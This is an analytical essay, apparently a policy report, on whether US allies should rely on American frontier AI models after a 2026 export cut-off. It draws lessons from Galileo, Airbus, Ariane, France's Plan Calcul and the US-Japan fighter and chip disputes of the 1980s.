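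A pause of a few weeks in testing does little direct harm, but it sets a worrying precedent. Britain is one of America's closest allies, runs probably the best-regarded institute of its kind, and was contributing safety research that American developers used. If those advantages did not protect Britain, an ally with less to offer should expect worse treatment.

### Whether allies turned to their own models

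European leaders reacted to the June order with much talk of independence. Woodward and Rogoyski report that President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (Rose, 2026) reports that German chancellor Friedrich Merz said Europe needed to catch up on technology.

In practice, the same governments asked for access that month. They pressed Lutnick for exemptions at the G7 dinner, and EU institutions openly demanded access to Mythos. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said it was in the shared interest of Europe and the United States that citizens and companies could safely use the best AI models. A government can seek access while building a national model, but this first response suggests that allies would rather use American models than replace them.

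In the Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the British minister answered worries about dependence by citing £1.6 billion for national AI capabilities, none of it meant to pay for a frontier model. Of the total, £500 million was for a fund that had launched in April, before the cut-off. The other £1.1 billion was for a plan to support AI hardware, which a government could hardly have drawn up in four days.

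Lord Tarassenko, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, told the minister that access to American models would fail again and asked her to fund a British one. He thought it would cost millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars, so even he was not proposing a frontier model. The minister promised only to look into it. She said Britain would do better to build "leverage over key parts of the value chain", meaning technologies that other countries cannot do without.

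Other supposed reactions are also older. Mistral and Helsing, a German maker of military AI, announced their defence alliance in February 2025, though The Next Web cites it as a sign that Europe is hedging. A group of British firms was already building an open-weight national model before 12 June. Kendall had said in April that Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security.

The cut-off therefore seems to have strengthened the case for programmes that governments had already begun, without yet prompting a new attempt to build frontier AI. It is too early to be sure, because national budgets take a year or more to change and access came back before most governments had to decide anything. A six-month cut-off might have had a very different effect.

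### Why a promise of access is hard to keep

A commitment problem arises when one side has good reason to make a promise now, will have good reason to break it later, and cannot be forced to keep it. The problem is severe for access to AI models because the United States can cut off an ally faster than the ally can build a replacement. The American government ended access in one evening. An ally that had disbanded its training teams would need to hire researchers, buy chips and secure electricity, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that power and cooling alone can take years to arrange.

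Some invented numbers show why the ally's speed affects the guarantor's behaviour. Suppose that the guarantor can gain 10 a year by squeezing the ally, for example by raising prices or demanding concessions in exchange for continued access. Once the ally has a substitute, the squeeze stops working, and the guarantor loses 15 a year in sales and cooperation. If the ally needs *T* years to find a substitute, then over ten years squeezing it is worth

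10*T* − 15(10 − *T*) = 25*T* − 150,

which is positive only if *T* is more than six years. A guarantor would leave alone an ally that could respond within two years, and would be tempted to squeeze one that needed eight.

Suppose the guarantor pulls so far ahead that it barely needs the ally's customers, data or scientists, and would lose only 2 a year after the ally found a substitute. Squeezing is then worth 12*T* − 20, which is positive once *T* exceeds about 20 months.

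| Time the ally needs to find a substitute | Value of squeezing while the guarantor needs the ally | Value of squeezing once it hardly does |
|---|---|---|
| **Two years** | −100 | 4 |
| **Eight years** | 50 | 76 |

The ally that kept a team capable of responding in two years was safe when it signed the agreement, but it later became a worthwhile target even though it had changed nothing and kept every promise. This is the most serious objection to trading a national programme for access, because the ally gives up the most at the start and its bargaining power may shrink every year afterwards.

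The actual events of 2026 look less like coercion. A safety concern seems to have prompted the June controls, and the United States is not known to have demanded anything from its allies before lifting them. American developers also earn a growing share of their revenue from foreign users, which gives them a reason to resist long interruptions. Allies mostly experienced unpredictability. CyberScoop quotes Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls in the George W. Bush administration, on "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

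In June, the order took the models away from American companies too, because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. Those companies had every reason to press for the models' return, which helped protect allies, but this protection may already be disappearing. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and the government would face much less pressure at home.

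### What would make access more reliable

**A treaty or standing assurance** could set out when the guarantor may restrict access. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy for those who lose access anyway. Allies had none of these in June, and all four would have helped them. But a guarantor that believes a model has become dangerous will not give six months' notice before restricting it, and most treaties on sensitive technology allow exceptions for national security.

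An exemption for named users is more promising. The letter of 26 June shows that the Commerce Department can suspend a model for the public and still let chosen organisations use it. The department took two weeks to choose those organisations, and it chose American ones. Allied cyber agencies and hospitals could be on a list agreed beforehand, so that a future order would exempt them immediately. The list would also be small enough for the guarantor to vet.

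Allies could legislate as well. In the Lords debate, one member asked for a law that would let the AI Security Institute delay dangerous models. A law could also require developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. The White House only made a request in September, so such a law would have given the companies a reason to decline it. The law would work much less well against a binding American order, because a developer would have to break one country's law or leave the smaller British market.

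**A data centre on allied soil** would not by itself have protected an ally's access to US models in June. The order required a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it would have covered a model serving German users whether it ran in Frankfurt or Virginia. The ally could have run another model in the data centre afterwards.

A copy of the weights comes closest to solving the problem, since no official in Washington can switch it off. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store weights locally, keep enough computing capacity to run them, and regularly practise moving important work over to them. A cut-off would then leave the ally with a weaker model instead of none. However, the models that allies most feared losing in June were also the ones that most worried the American government, so it would be least likely to let developers give allies copies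 of them. A realistic agreement might give allies the weights of each model a year after its release.

Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, can serve the same purpose without anyone's agreement. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend using at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 support the preference for different countries, because Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors but answer to the same government.

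**Phased commitments** limit what either side can lose at once. The ally might first agree to keep its training runs below a certain size while the guarantor gave it early access to models for testing. It could then merge or close some projects in exchange for a guaranteed share of computing capacity. If the guarantor stopped delivering, the ally would lose only what it had conceded in that stage.

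The guarantor can reverse most of its steps more easily than the ally can. It can withdraw testing rights and reserved capacity overnight, but the ally would struggle to reassemble a research team whose members have taken other jobs. The guarantor should therefore deliver what it cannot take back, such as older weights and chips, before the ally closes anything. The ally should also stop short of the last stage and keep a small team that still trains models. In the example, keeping such a team cuts the time the ally needs to respond from eight years to two.

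Penalties could directly reduce the guarantor's incentive to squeeze an ally. If the ally needed four years to respond and the guarantor no longer needed the ally much, squeezing would be worth 12 × 4 − 20 = 28, so a penalty of more than 28 would remove the incentive. The guarantor would have to deposit the money somewhere it could not easily recover it, such as an account at the ally's central bank. An ally could also insist that its pledge lapse automatically if access stopped, which would not hurt the guarantor as long as it maintained access. But this would be a weak threat once the ally had lost the expertise to train a frontier model.

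A deposit would do much less to prevent another interruption like the one on 12 June. A government that thinks a model could help someone shut down a power grid will forfeit the money without much hesitation, and its allies might well agree with the decision. An ally cannot count on changing the guarantor's mind in time, so it needs a working substitute and a place on the list of exempted users.

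## Why Europe built Airbus and Galileo

Since the 1960s, western European governments have repeatedly had to choose between relying on American technology and paying for their own. They often paid for their own, even though they were American allies and the American product usually worked well. This suggests that military protection does not make allies content to depend on the guarantor's industry.

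### Galileo

The Global Positioning System (GPS) consists of American satellites that broadcast precise time signals, which receivers use to calculate their position. The US military runs the system, and anyone can use the civilian signal for free. *Galileo* (Gleason, 2009) describes how deeply other countries came to rely on GPS. Banks, phone networks and power grids used its timing, and a Dutch institute calculated that a two-day failure would cost Europe's transport industry €220 million.

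Europeans worried about relying on GPS because the American military controlled it and could change the signal at will. Until May 2000, the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. The EU first approved its own navigation system, Galileo, in December 1994. The European Commission argued that Galileo would bring jobs and market share as well as independence, so fear of a cut-off was not the only motive.

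According to Gleason, the United States at first opposed Galileo because American companies would lose a profitable monopoly, enemies could navigate by signals the US military did not control, and a more independent Europe might weaken NATO. AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) quotes a letter that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy US defence secretary, sent to EU defence ministers on 1 December 2001. Wolfowitz wrote that Galileo might use the same frequencies as a new military GPS signal, which would make it hard for the United States to deny satellite navigation to an enemy while keeping its own.

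Wolfowitz asked the ministers to pass this on to their transport colleagues, who were about to discuss Galileo's funding. On 7 December six countries, including Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, opposed releasing €450 million for development (Dombey 2001). The letter may have influenced them, but European governments were already arguing about whether they needed the system and who should pay. American pressure also gave Galileo's supporters an argument. The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* reports that President Jacques Chirac of France warned of "vassal status" if Europeans abandoned the project. The transport ministers released the money in March 2002.

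Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, raised Galileo again with his British counterpart that June, according to Hansard (2002). But the US gradually stopped trying to prevent Galileo and focused on its frequencies. In a diplomatic cable published by Scoop, an American delegation told Italian officials that it accepted Galileo as a reality. Under an agreement of June 2004, the EU chose signals that would keep clear of the US military signal, and both sides agreed to make their civilian signals work together.

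In 2001, estimates of Galileo's cost ranged from €3.4 billion to €4 billion. The private companies that had planned to share the cost withdrew in 2007, the EU took over the funding, and the total has since passed €10 billion. Galileo began providing services in December 2016, 22 years after its first approval, and most new smartphones now use it together with GPS.

Europe spent that money on a system that, for an ordinary phone user, largely duplicates GPS, which is free. The United States failed to stop Galileo but got the technical change its military most needed. A guarantor worried about an ally's frontier model might likewise achieve more by negotiating over safeguards than by opposing the model.

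### Airbus

European governments founded Airbus mainly to save their aircraft industry. British and French aircraft deliveries fell by half between 1960 and 1967, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* (2025). Roger Béteille, the project's first technical director, recalled in FlightGlobal's *Airbus 50* that no European manufacturer had an aircraft that could compete worldwide with American ones. In 1967 Britain, France and West Germany agreed to pay for developing a joint airliner. Britain left when its partners chose a cheaper American engine over a Rolls-Royce one, and later returned with a smaller stake.

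The main subsidy was launch aid. Governments lent the manufacturer money to develop a new aircraft, and it repaid them through a royalty on each sale. If the aircraft sold badly, taxpayers bore much of the loss. The first model, the A300, entered service in 1974, soon after a sharp rise in oil prices, and few airlines other than state-owned ones such as Air France wanted it. To win its first American customer in 1977, Airbus lent Eastern Airlines four aircraft for a dollar. American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing* dates Airbus's first operating profit to 1990, 20 years after the company began.

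In 1990 the US Commerce Department published a review of Airbus by Gellman Research Associates. *An Economic and Financial Review of Airbus Industrie* found that the French, West German and British governments had paid out $8.2 billion and promised another $5.3 billion. They had covered almost 75% of the cost of developing the aircraft. Gellman predicted that no Airbus programme would become commercially viable in the foreseeable future, and that the A320 would still be $4.9 billion short in 2008.

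The A320 instead became the most popular airliner family in history, and by 2019 Airbus had overtaken Boeing as the largest aerospace company by revenue. Boeing contributed to this by cutting costs at the expense of engineering, and two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. But Gellman Research Associates may have been right that no private investor would have paid for Airbus. At the 8.7% interest rate used in the assessment, a dollar received after 20 years is worth only 19 cents at the start. The governments were willing to wait because they also wanted skilled jobs and an aircraft industry.

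The American objection to Airbus was commercial. Boeing and McDonnell Douglas persuaded the US government to seek limits on Airbus's subsidies, and a 1992 agreement capped launch aid at a third of development costs, according to Leeham News' *Pontifications*. In 2004 the United States filed a case at the World Trade Organization, and the EU filed a similar one over support for Boeing. Each side eventually won the right to impose tariffs, and in 2021 they suspended the tariffs for five years. Throughout the dispute, the United States kept its promise to defend the countries subsidising Airbus.

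Airbus never tried to do without American suppliers. Its salesmen in the United States often pointed out that American components made up a third of the A300's value. An allied AI developer that bought its chips from Nvidia would similarly give an American company a stake in its success, though the US government could still block those sales.

### Computers for the French bomb

The United States had a security reason for withholding computers from France. In August 1963 President Kennedy made all American assistance to France depend on the country's nuclear policy and its integration into NATO, according to Inria's *Séminaire supercalculateurs* (2013). The French atomic energy agency, which designed the country's nuclear weapons, wanted one of the very large computers that American companies announced in 1964. The US government refused an export licence in May 1965.

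Late in 1966 the French government began the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a national computer industry, and set up a company called CII to build the machines. The American refusal to supply a supercomputer to France's atomic agency probably helped persuade ministers that France needed its own industry. It cannot explain the whole plan, because CII was mainly meant to make mid-range business computers and its ideas for a very large one stayed vague. The American company General Electric had also bought into Bull, France's leading computer maker, in 1964. In October 1966 the United States agreed to lift the ban for the atomic agency's civilian side, which received an American supercomputer a year later.

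The agency's weapons division remained under the ban, but France still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968. Billaud, who worked on the project, recounts that a tip from a foreign source helped it succeed sooner. The ban caused resentment and perhaps some delay.

The Plan Calcul did not produce a lasting rival to the American computer companies. *Plan Calcul* (2022) argues that the French government had wanted a normal commercial industry but ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer. In 1973 CII, Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands formed Unidata, a consortium meant to challenge IBM. Each partner pushed its own designs, engineers duplicated one another's work, and the consortium collapsed within two years. France then merged CII into a company part-owned by the American firm Honeywell.

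### Rockets for European satellites

In the 1960s most international satellite communication went through Intelsat, an organisation in which the United States held a majority share. The United States had a policy of not helping foreign satellites that might compete with Intelsat. When France and West Germany asked NASA in 1968 to launch their two Symphonie communications satellites, NASA offered to do so for a fee if the satellites were experimental. The project's directors took this as a refusal to launch a commercial version.

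European countries had been working on a rocket called Europa since the early 1960s, and France wanted one whatever the Americans did. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* nevertheless presents the Symphonie dispute as the impetus for Ariane, the European rocket. In 1966 the United States offered parts and technical help for Europa. Robert McNamara, then US defence secretary, hoped civilian space work would divert European effort from nuclear missiles, but France went on developing its own missiles.

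The United States then made an offer much like the one proposed for AI. In 1969 NASA invited the Europeans to help build the Space Shuttle and other new spacecraft. NASA's head, Thomas Paine, hoped the Europeans would give up their troubled rocket and put the money into the joint programme. They would have paid about $1 billion over ten years, roughly what they expected their own rocket to cost. In return they wanted American launches without political conditions.

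American officials at first seemed willing. In October 1970 they said they would launch a European communications satellite unless two-thirds of Intelsat's members objected. Four months later, under pressure from the American satellite industry, they reversed the rule and required two-thirds to approve. The next day, a White House official complained that the whole deal would give away American know-how for too little in return. NASA's acting head feared that the change would end any chance of European participation unless the United States promised its support in the vote.

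The Europa rocket failed for the last time in November 1971. In July 1973 ten countries agreed on a package that gave each of the three largest what it wanted. France would lead Ariane's development and pay most of its cost, West Germany would build a laboratory for the Shuttle, and Britain would get a satellite for communicating with ships. In ESA's *The origins of Ariane* (2009), the Belgian minister Charles Hanin recalls the American launch conditions as "totally unacceptable". André Lebeau, a former head of the French space agency, thought that Ariane's supporters could never have won approval if the United States had simply sold launches for the two Symphonie satellites.

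The Symphonie satellites went up on American rockets in 1974 and 1975. NASA allowed only experimental and humanitarian uses of them, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*. Ariane first flew in December 1979. *Arianespace and the Ariane Family of Rockets* reports that through the 1990s Ariane's operator sold more than half of the rockets that launched commercial satellites.

Ariane later lost that lead. When Europe planned its current rocket, Ariane 6, more than a decade ago, officials thought making it reusable was not worth the extra cost and time, AFP reports. SpaceX, an American company, made its Falcon 9 reusable and much cheaper. European firms managed seven launches in 2025, against 193 from the United States, according to The Parliament Magazine's *The EU's space ambition has a rocket problem*. In 2023 the European Commission signed a €180 million deal for SpaceX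 to launch Galileo satellites.

### Which programmes lasted

The programmes that lasted had public money for decades, a technology that changed slowly, and buyers or users at home.

| Programme | Public support | Pace of the technology | Home market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Airbus** | Launch aid over five decades | Slow | State-owned airlines | Overtook Boeing |
| **Galileo** | Almost entirely public after 2007 | Slow | Any phone can receive it free | Works alongside GPS |
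| **Ariane** | Long-term, led by France | Slow until reusable rockets | European public satellites | Led in the 1990s, then fell behind |
| **Plan Calcul and Unidata** | Less than ten years | Fast | Mainly French public bodies | No lasting rival |
| **Concorde** | About £16 billion in today's money | Slow | British and French state airlines | Retired in 2003 |

Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, shows that these advantages are not enough. It had generous government funding and two loyal airlines, but too few passengers would pay the fares. Béteille asked airlines what they wanted and shrank the A300 when they said it was too big. The Airbus partners also left daily decisions to a small headquarters in Toulouse, following a principle that Smithsonian Magazine's *The Contender* sums up as doing the opposite of Concorde.

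Works in Progress argues that governments are generally better at supporting companies in established markets where innovation is gradual. That would explain why Europe caught up in airliners but not in computers or internet search. It also suggests that Europe would struggle to catch up in AI, where a model can lose its lead within months.

### What a joint frontier model would cost

Leicht estimates that a joint allied attempt at a frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. By 2018, Airbus had received a total of just over $22 billion in launch aid, not adjusted for inflation. The AI project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, 750 times as many as Mistral used to train Large 4. Leicht expects every six months of delay to add roughly $100 billion to the cost.

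The ideal group would be the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. Leicht would set up something like a private company, hire leading engineers from existing laboratories and give them as much freedom as possible. One official from each country would handle the politics. Members would have to treat the model as a strategic asset, like a warplane, because nobody could promise it would earn its money back. Leicht thinks the members could afford it together, but that their finance ministries would probably refuse to pay.

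Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, are more hopeful. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. Under their plan, countries could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and would get guaranteed access to the models. A few central laboratories would do most of the work under appointed leaders and government oversight. The project would focus on better methods and on models reliable enough for hospitals, banks and other cautious customers, instead of trying to match American spending.

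The two estimates differ so much partly because Abecassis and colleagues give the price of one training run and one cluster, whereas a leading company may pay for several of each and for many failed experiments. Their plan relies on five large EU computing centres, each with at least 100,000 AI chips by 2027. Together these would have about as many chips as one American data centre, Colossus 2, and a sixth of the number Leicht thinks necessary. Abecassis and colleagues concede that keeping up with the frontier would probably take significantly more investment, so their figures are a fair guide to the cost of coming close once, while Leicht's better reflect the cost of staying there.

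Abecassis and colleagues also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. They hope many would return for good salaries and an inspiring project. But the count includes anyone born outside the two countries, even people who are settled at American companies.

### Whether AI moves too fast for a late entrant

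Airbus could succeed despite starting late because airlines flew the same Boeing and McDonnell Douglas models for more than two decades. A frontier AI project would have to catch up with models that keep improving. The blueprint assumes that the cost of the leading training run grows by a factor of 2.4 each year. If the allies took four years to prepare a run as expensive as the leading one on the day they started, the leader would by then be spending 2.4⁴, or about 33, times as much. Better algorithms would improve the allies' model in the meantime, but the leader would have them too.

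Leicht warns that an allied project would at first need American chips and coding agents, and that Washington could withhold both. Airbus faced no comparable danger from its American suppliers, which welcomed its business.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek came fairly close to the frontier with much less money. A late entrant could catch up if progress slowed, and even an unsuccessful project would leave behind data centres and trained staff. But they accept that the gap could widen if AI begins to match the best human researchers at improving AI. The allies would have to commit most of the money before they knew whether the gap would narrow or widen.

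A joint model might still be worth having as insurance, like Galileo, which arrived more than 20 years after GPS and did not have to be better. A model that trailed the frontier by a year would have been useful in June 2026 to anyone who lost a service and had no replacement. But allies can already get much of that insurance from Mistral or from downloaded Chinese models, for a tiny fraction of $500 billion. The case for a joint project would be stronger if governments stopped developers from releasing the weights of their most capable models, as Abecassis and colleagues expect.

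A guarantor could prevent a joint project without winning over every ally. France pressed hardest for Ariane, and Chirac fought for Galileo, but both programmes needed money from countries that were fairly content with American technology. Britain was happy to use American rockets, and Germany was among the countries that resisted paying for Galileo in 2001. France would need such partners even more for a $500 billion model. Giving Germany, Britain and Japan reliable access might therefore stop the project even if France refused every offer, but imposing a condition like the one Washington added in 1971 could push them into paying for it.

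## How the United States used the alliance to limit Japanese technology

In the 1980s the United States won large concessions from Japan, whereas its complaints about Airbus did not stop Airbus. The Japanese government gave up a plan to build its own fighter aircraft, restrained its chip exports and pressed Japanese companies to buy foreign chips. Like West Germany, Japan relied on American protection, but it also sold about $85 billion of goods a year to American buyers, far more than any European ally did, and Congress was angry about how little Japan bought in return.

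### The fighter Japan wanted to build

American occupation forces barred Japanese companies from making military aircraft until well into the Korean War. Later, American officials encouraged them to build US fighters under licence. *Troubled Partnership* (Lorell 1995), a history funded by the US Air Force, describes how the companies combined what they learned with their own work on electronics and materials. By the mid-1980s they were developing a single-piece carbon-fibre wing and an advanced radar. In 1985 the Japanese government tentatively approved a domestically designed fighter, the FSX.

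American manufacturers complained to the Pentagon, which had its own objections. It wanted allies to use compatible equipment and not spend scarce money duplicating American aircraft. It also feared that an independent arms industry would help Japan pursue a more independent security policy. The Pentagon proposed that Japan adapt an American fighter instead.

For almost two years the argument was mainly technical. Japanese officials said that no American design met their needs, and American experts replied that Japan had underestimated development costs by a factor of two or three, but neither side persuaded the other.

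Early in 1987 Pentagon officials stopped trying to keep the fighter separate from the trade deficit. In April the United States imposed tariffs on Japanese electronics in a dispute over chips. Senators reportedly told a Japanese envoy that buying an American fighter would show goodwill and help guarantee the security relationship. In May the public learned that Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. In June Richard Armitage, a senior Pentagon official, warned that rejecting American leadership on the fighter would fundamentally change the alliance.

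Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone indicated in August that Japan would probably give way, and cited the need for stable security ties. In October Japan chose to adapt the American F-16.

The two governments agreed terms in November 1988. Japan would pay for everything and Mitsubishi would lead the project, but American companies would get 40% of the development work. The United States would receive any improvements based on F-16 technology for free, and could license technology that Japan had developed by itself.

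### The 1989 renegotiation

Congress attacked the agreement within months. Many members thought the United States was giving aircraft technology to its strongest commercial rival, and some wanted Japan to buy finished F-16s. The Commerce Department demanded a permanent role in the project and drew up a list of 20 technologies to protect.

The hardest item was source code, the human-readable text of the programs that run the aircraft. Critics feared that Japan would use the F-16's flight-control software to help build airliners. President George H. W. Bush decided to withhold that code and share only a cleaned-up version of the code for the mission computer, which combines data from the radar and other sensors. He also asked for a guaranteed share of production. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Japan Agree on FSX Jet Fighter* reported that American companies would get about 40% of that work too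 under the final terms.

Some Japanese officials thought reopening a signed agreement bordered on treachery. The Defence Agency resisted the new demands, and a group in the ruling party called for an all-Japanese aircraft. The Foreign Ministry argued that the alliance mattered more than the fighter, and Japan conceded again. Congress still voted for further conditions. Bush vetoed them, and in September 1989 the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto.

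### What the aircraft cost and delivered

Japan regained much of the control it had conceded. It wrote its own flight-control software, although American companies expected this to add one to three years to the project. Its engineers designed a new wing without General Dynamics, the maker of the F-16, which had expected to help. By the end of 1990 they were changing more than 95% of the F-16's engineering drawings. When the United States refused most of Japan's requests to make American components under licence, Japan developed more of its own.

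These choices were expensive. In February 1990 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), estimated in *U.S.-Japan FSX Codevelopment* that 130 of the aircraft would cost Japan about twice as much as fighters bought off the shelf. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1992) reported that development costs had risen about 70% from the original estimate of $1.1 billion. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft* (1997) put the cost of the whole programme at about $14 billion.

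Japan received the first aircraft, by then called the F-2, in September 2000. It cost about 12 billion yen and had a reputation as the most expensive fighter on record, according to The Japan Times' *First F-2 fighter delivered to ASDF* (2000). The original projection was 8 billion yen. MILAVIA reports that the Defence Agency later decided to stop buying the F-2 because it cost as much as the larger, more capable F-15 and had little room for new equipment. Japan ended up with fewer than 100 F-2s.

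American companies received about $1.2 billion of development work and expected another $4.1 billion from producing all 130 aircraft, at no cost to the US government. The technology they received was less valuable. American visitors found the radar less advanced than expected and the wing too costly to make. Lockheed, which had taken over the F-16, did use some of the tooling methods elsewhere. Japan also claimed eight more technologies as its own and withheld full access to them while the two governments argued.

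Lorell suggests that Japanese industry may have done better than it would have alone, because it could experiment on a proven design. GAO thought the industry gained less capability than it would have from an all-Japanese project. By either account, Japan had learned to develop an advanced fighter, which the Pentagon had set out to prevent.

### The chip agreement

The chip dispute started with commercial complaints. Japanese companies' share of the market for DRAMs, a standard kind of memory chip, rose from under 30% in 1978 to about 75% in 1986, while the American share fell from 70% to 20%. American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices, and accused Japan of closing its home market.

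Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, is sceptical of both complaints. Weak demand accounted for three-quarters of the American companies' lost revenue in 1985, and Japanese companies were losing money too. American producers made 83% of sales in the United States and 55% in Europe but only 11% in Japan. Irwin points out that this could simply mean each country's producers did best at home.

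The US government was nevertheless preparing import duties and considering wider sanctions. To avoid them, Japan signed an agreement in September 1986, promising to prevent dumping in other countries as well as in the United States and to help foreign companies sell more chips in Japan.

The most disputed passage of the 1986 U.S.-Japan semiconductor agreement was in a secret side letter. In it, Japan recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years ("The World and Japan" Database, *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter*, 1986). Japan welcomed the prospect but did not guarantee it. American chipmakers held only 8.1% of the market in the first half of 1986 (Los Angeles Times, *Pact With Japan*).

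Japan's trade ministry had no legal power to make private companies charge more or buy American. It pressed them to cut output, but at first had trouble getting them to comply. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports. Kunkel's *Semiconductor agreement* calls these the first such sanctions on Japan since the Second World War. The tariffs covered less than half a percent of Japan's exports to the United States, but Congress was considering much broader penalties.

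Reagan lifted some of the tariffs after finding that the dumping had stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Microchip Talks Generate Heat but Little Else*. Foreign companies took longer to meet the market-share target, reaching 20.2% at the end of 1992. Irwin attributes this mainly to pressure from the trade ministry and the American companies' larger presence in Japan.

Washington also discouraged a Japanese takeover of an American chipmaker. In October 1986 Fujitsu agreed to buy 80% of Fairchild Semiconductor, which had military customers and already belonged to Schlumberger, a company with French roots. The US commerce and defence secretaries objected, and Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987 before the government had formally blocked the deal. The next year Congress gave the president clear authority to stop foreign takeovers on security grounds.

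### Why Japan lost its lead in chips

Some people in Japan still blame the 1986 agreement for the industry's decline. Japan Press Weekly's *US pressure leads to downfall of Japan's semiconductor industry* (2022) reports that Tomoko Tamura, a Communist member of parliament, made that case to a committee. Her party has long opposed the alliance, but the resentment extends beyond the party. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan titled its history of the agreement's market-share target *The Absurd "20% Share Problem"*.

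The timing does not fit the accusation very well. Japanese companies still had 51% of worldwide chip sales two years after the agreement, according to CSIS's *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today*. Their share has since fallen below 10%. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *In chip renaissance, Japan is learning from past mistakes* treats the agreement as only one cause of the decline.

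Japanese companies eventually lost more than 40 percentage points of the world market, but the 20% target could have directly caused only about four points of that fall. In 1986 Japan accounted for about $9 billion of a $25 billion world market, or 36%. If foreign companies' share of Japanese sales rose by 12 percentage points, Japanese companies would have lost 12% of 36%, or about four percentage points of the world market.

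The promise to stop dumping probably mattered more. When Japanese companies cut output, memory chips became more expensive, and the companies reportedly made $1.2 billion in profit on one type of chip in 1988. The high prices also helped South Korean companies, which the agreement did not cover, enter the market sooner. American chipmakers gained less than they had hoped. Only two of those that sold memory chips to other companies, Texas Instruments and Micron, were still making DRAMs. American computer makers had to pay more for memory, and they successfully lobbied to have the dumping rules removed when the governments renewed the agreement in 1991.

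South Korea would probably have become a strong competitor anyway. Stanford FSI's *Japan's Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry* lists Korean competition and American trade friction among the causes of decline, along with Japan's failure to adapt when the industry split between companies that design chips and "foundries" that make them. The rising yen also hurt Japanese chipmakers. A dollar bought about 240 yen in 1985 and about 130 in 1988, so the dollar cost of a chip that cost 480 yen to make rose from $2.00 to about $3.70. The agreement probably hastened the decline, but it does not explain why Japan was slow to adapt over the following decades.

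### Which leverage did the work

The United States had leverage because Japan depended on it militarily, needed to sell to American buyers, and could not easily replace the parts and technical data that the United States controlled.

| | Military dependence | Access to the US market | Control of key components |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice of fighter, 1987** | Made a quarrel risky for Japan | Probably decisive | Minor |
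| **Terms for the fighter, 1989** | Persuaded the Foreign Ministry | In the background | Strong for the engine, weak for software |
| **Chips, 1986–87** | Little visible role | Decisive | Minor |

Military dependence was not enough to make Japan give up its fighter. The Pentagon made nearly the same arguments against planned European aircraft, and failed. West Germany joined one of those projects, the Eurofighter, although it needed American troops at least as much as Japan did. Japan resisted for two years, then gave way within four months of the tariffs. Lorell also ranks the trade disputes as the most important cause. But Nakasone's explanation suggests that trade pressure worked partly because Japanese leaders feared that the quarrel would damage the alliance.

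The US government had more success with Israel, which cancelled its Lavi fighter in August 1987. Israel relied on American aid to pay for the aircraft, so Washington had more direct leverage over Israel than over Japan, which was paying for its own project.

Once Japan had chosen the F-16, American control of components mattered because Japan needed American technical data and an American engine. The engine maker, General Electric, let a Japanese company produce a growing share of the engine but kept the most critical technology, for which Japan had no substitute. Japan could write its own flight-control software, however, so the United States lost influence over that part of the aircraft by withholding the code.

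### Japan's choice of partners in 2022

In 1993 a Japanese defence expert, Tetsuo Tamama, said that the FSX would be a success "if we never repeat it again". When Japan looked for a successor to the F-2, Lockheed Martin offered a design based on its F-22, with electronics from the F-35. DefenseMirror's *Lockheed Martin's Proposal for Japan's New Stealth Fighter Jet to Cost $178M* reports that each aircraft would have cost more than 20 billion yen.

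Japan instead joined Britain and Italy in 2022 to develop a new fighter. The partners plan to have it in service in 2035, according to Großwald's *GCAP Agency Awards Edgewing a GBP 4.6 Billion Development Contract* (2026). In July 2026 they awarded an 18-month contract for detailed design to Edgewing, a joint venture of British, Italian and Japanese firms.

Japanese planners wanted a leading role in the design and the freedom to upgrade the aircraft themselves. The FSX experience probably strengthened both wishes, but even without it, Lockheed's price would have been a reason to look elsewhere. Japan was also buying large numbers of American F-35s, and the United States publicly supported the project with Britain and Italy. The alliance survived the FSX dispute, but American companies lost the main foreign role in Japan's next fighter.

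### Whether similar pressure could hold back an ally's frontier AI

Trade pressure might well get an ally to sign a pledge on frontier AI. Japan and South Korea would be the most exposed, since both sell a great deal to the United States and host its troops. But tariffs over AI models would be harder to justify now, because allied developers are far behind American ones, whereas in the 1980s Congress had a grievance because Japanese chipmakers were beating their American competitors. An ally also has to believe that signing will bring relief from trade pressure. The United States put new tariffs on Japanese goods in 2025 without any dispute over AI, so Japan might doubt that a pledge would protect its exports for long.

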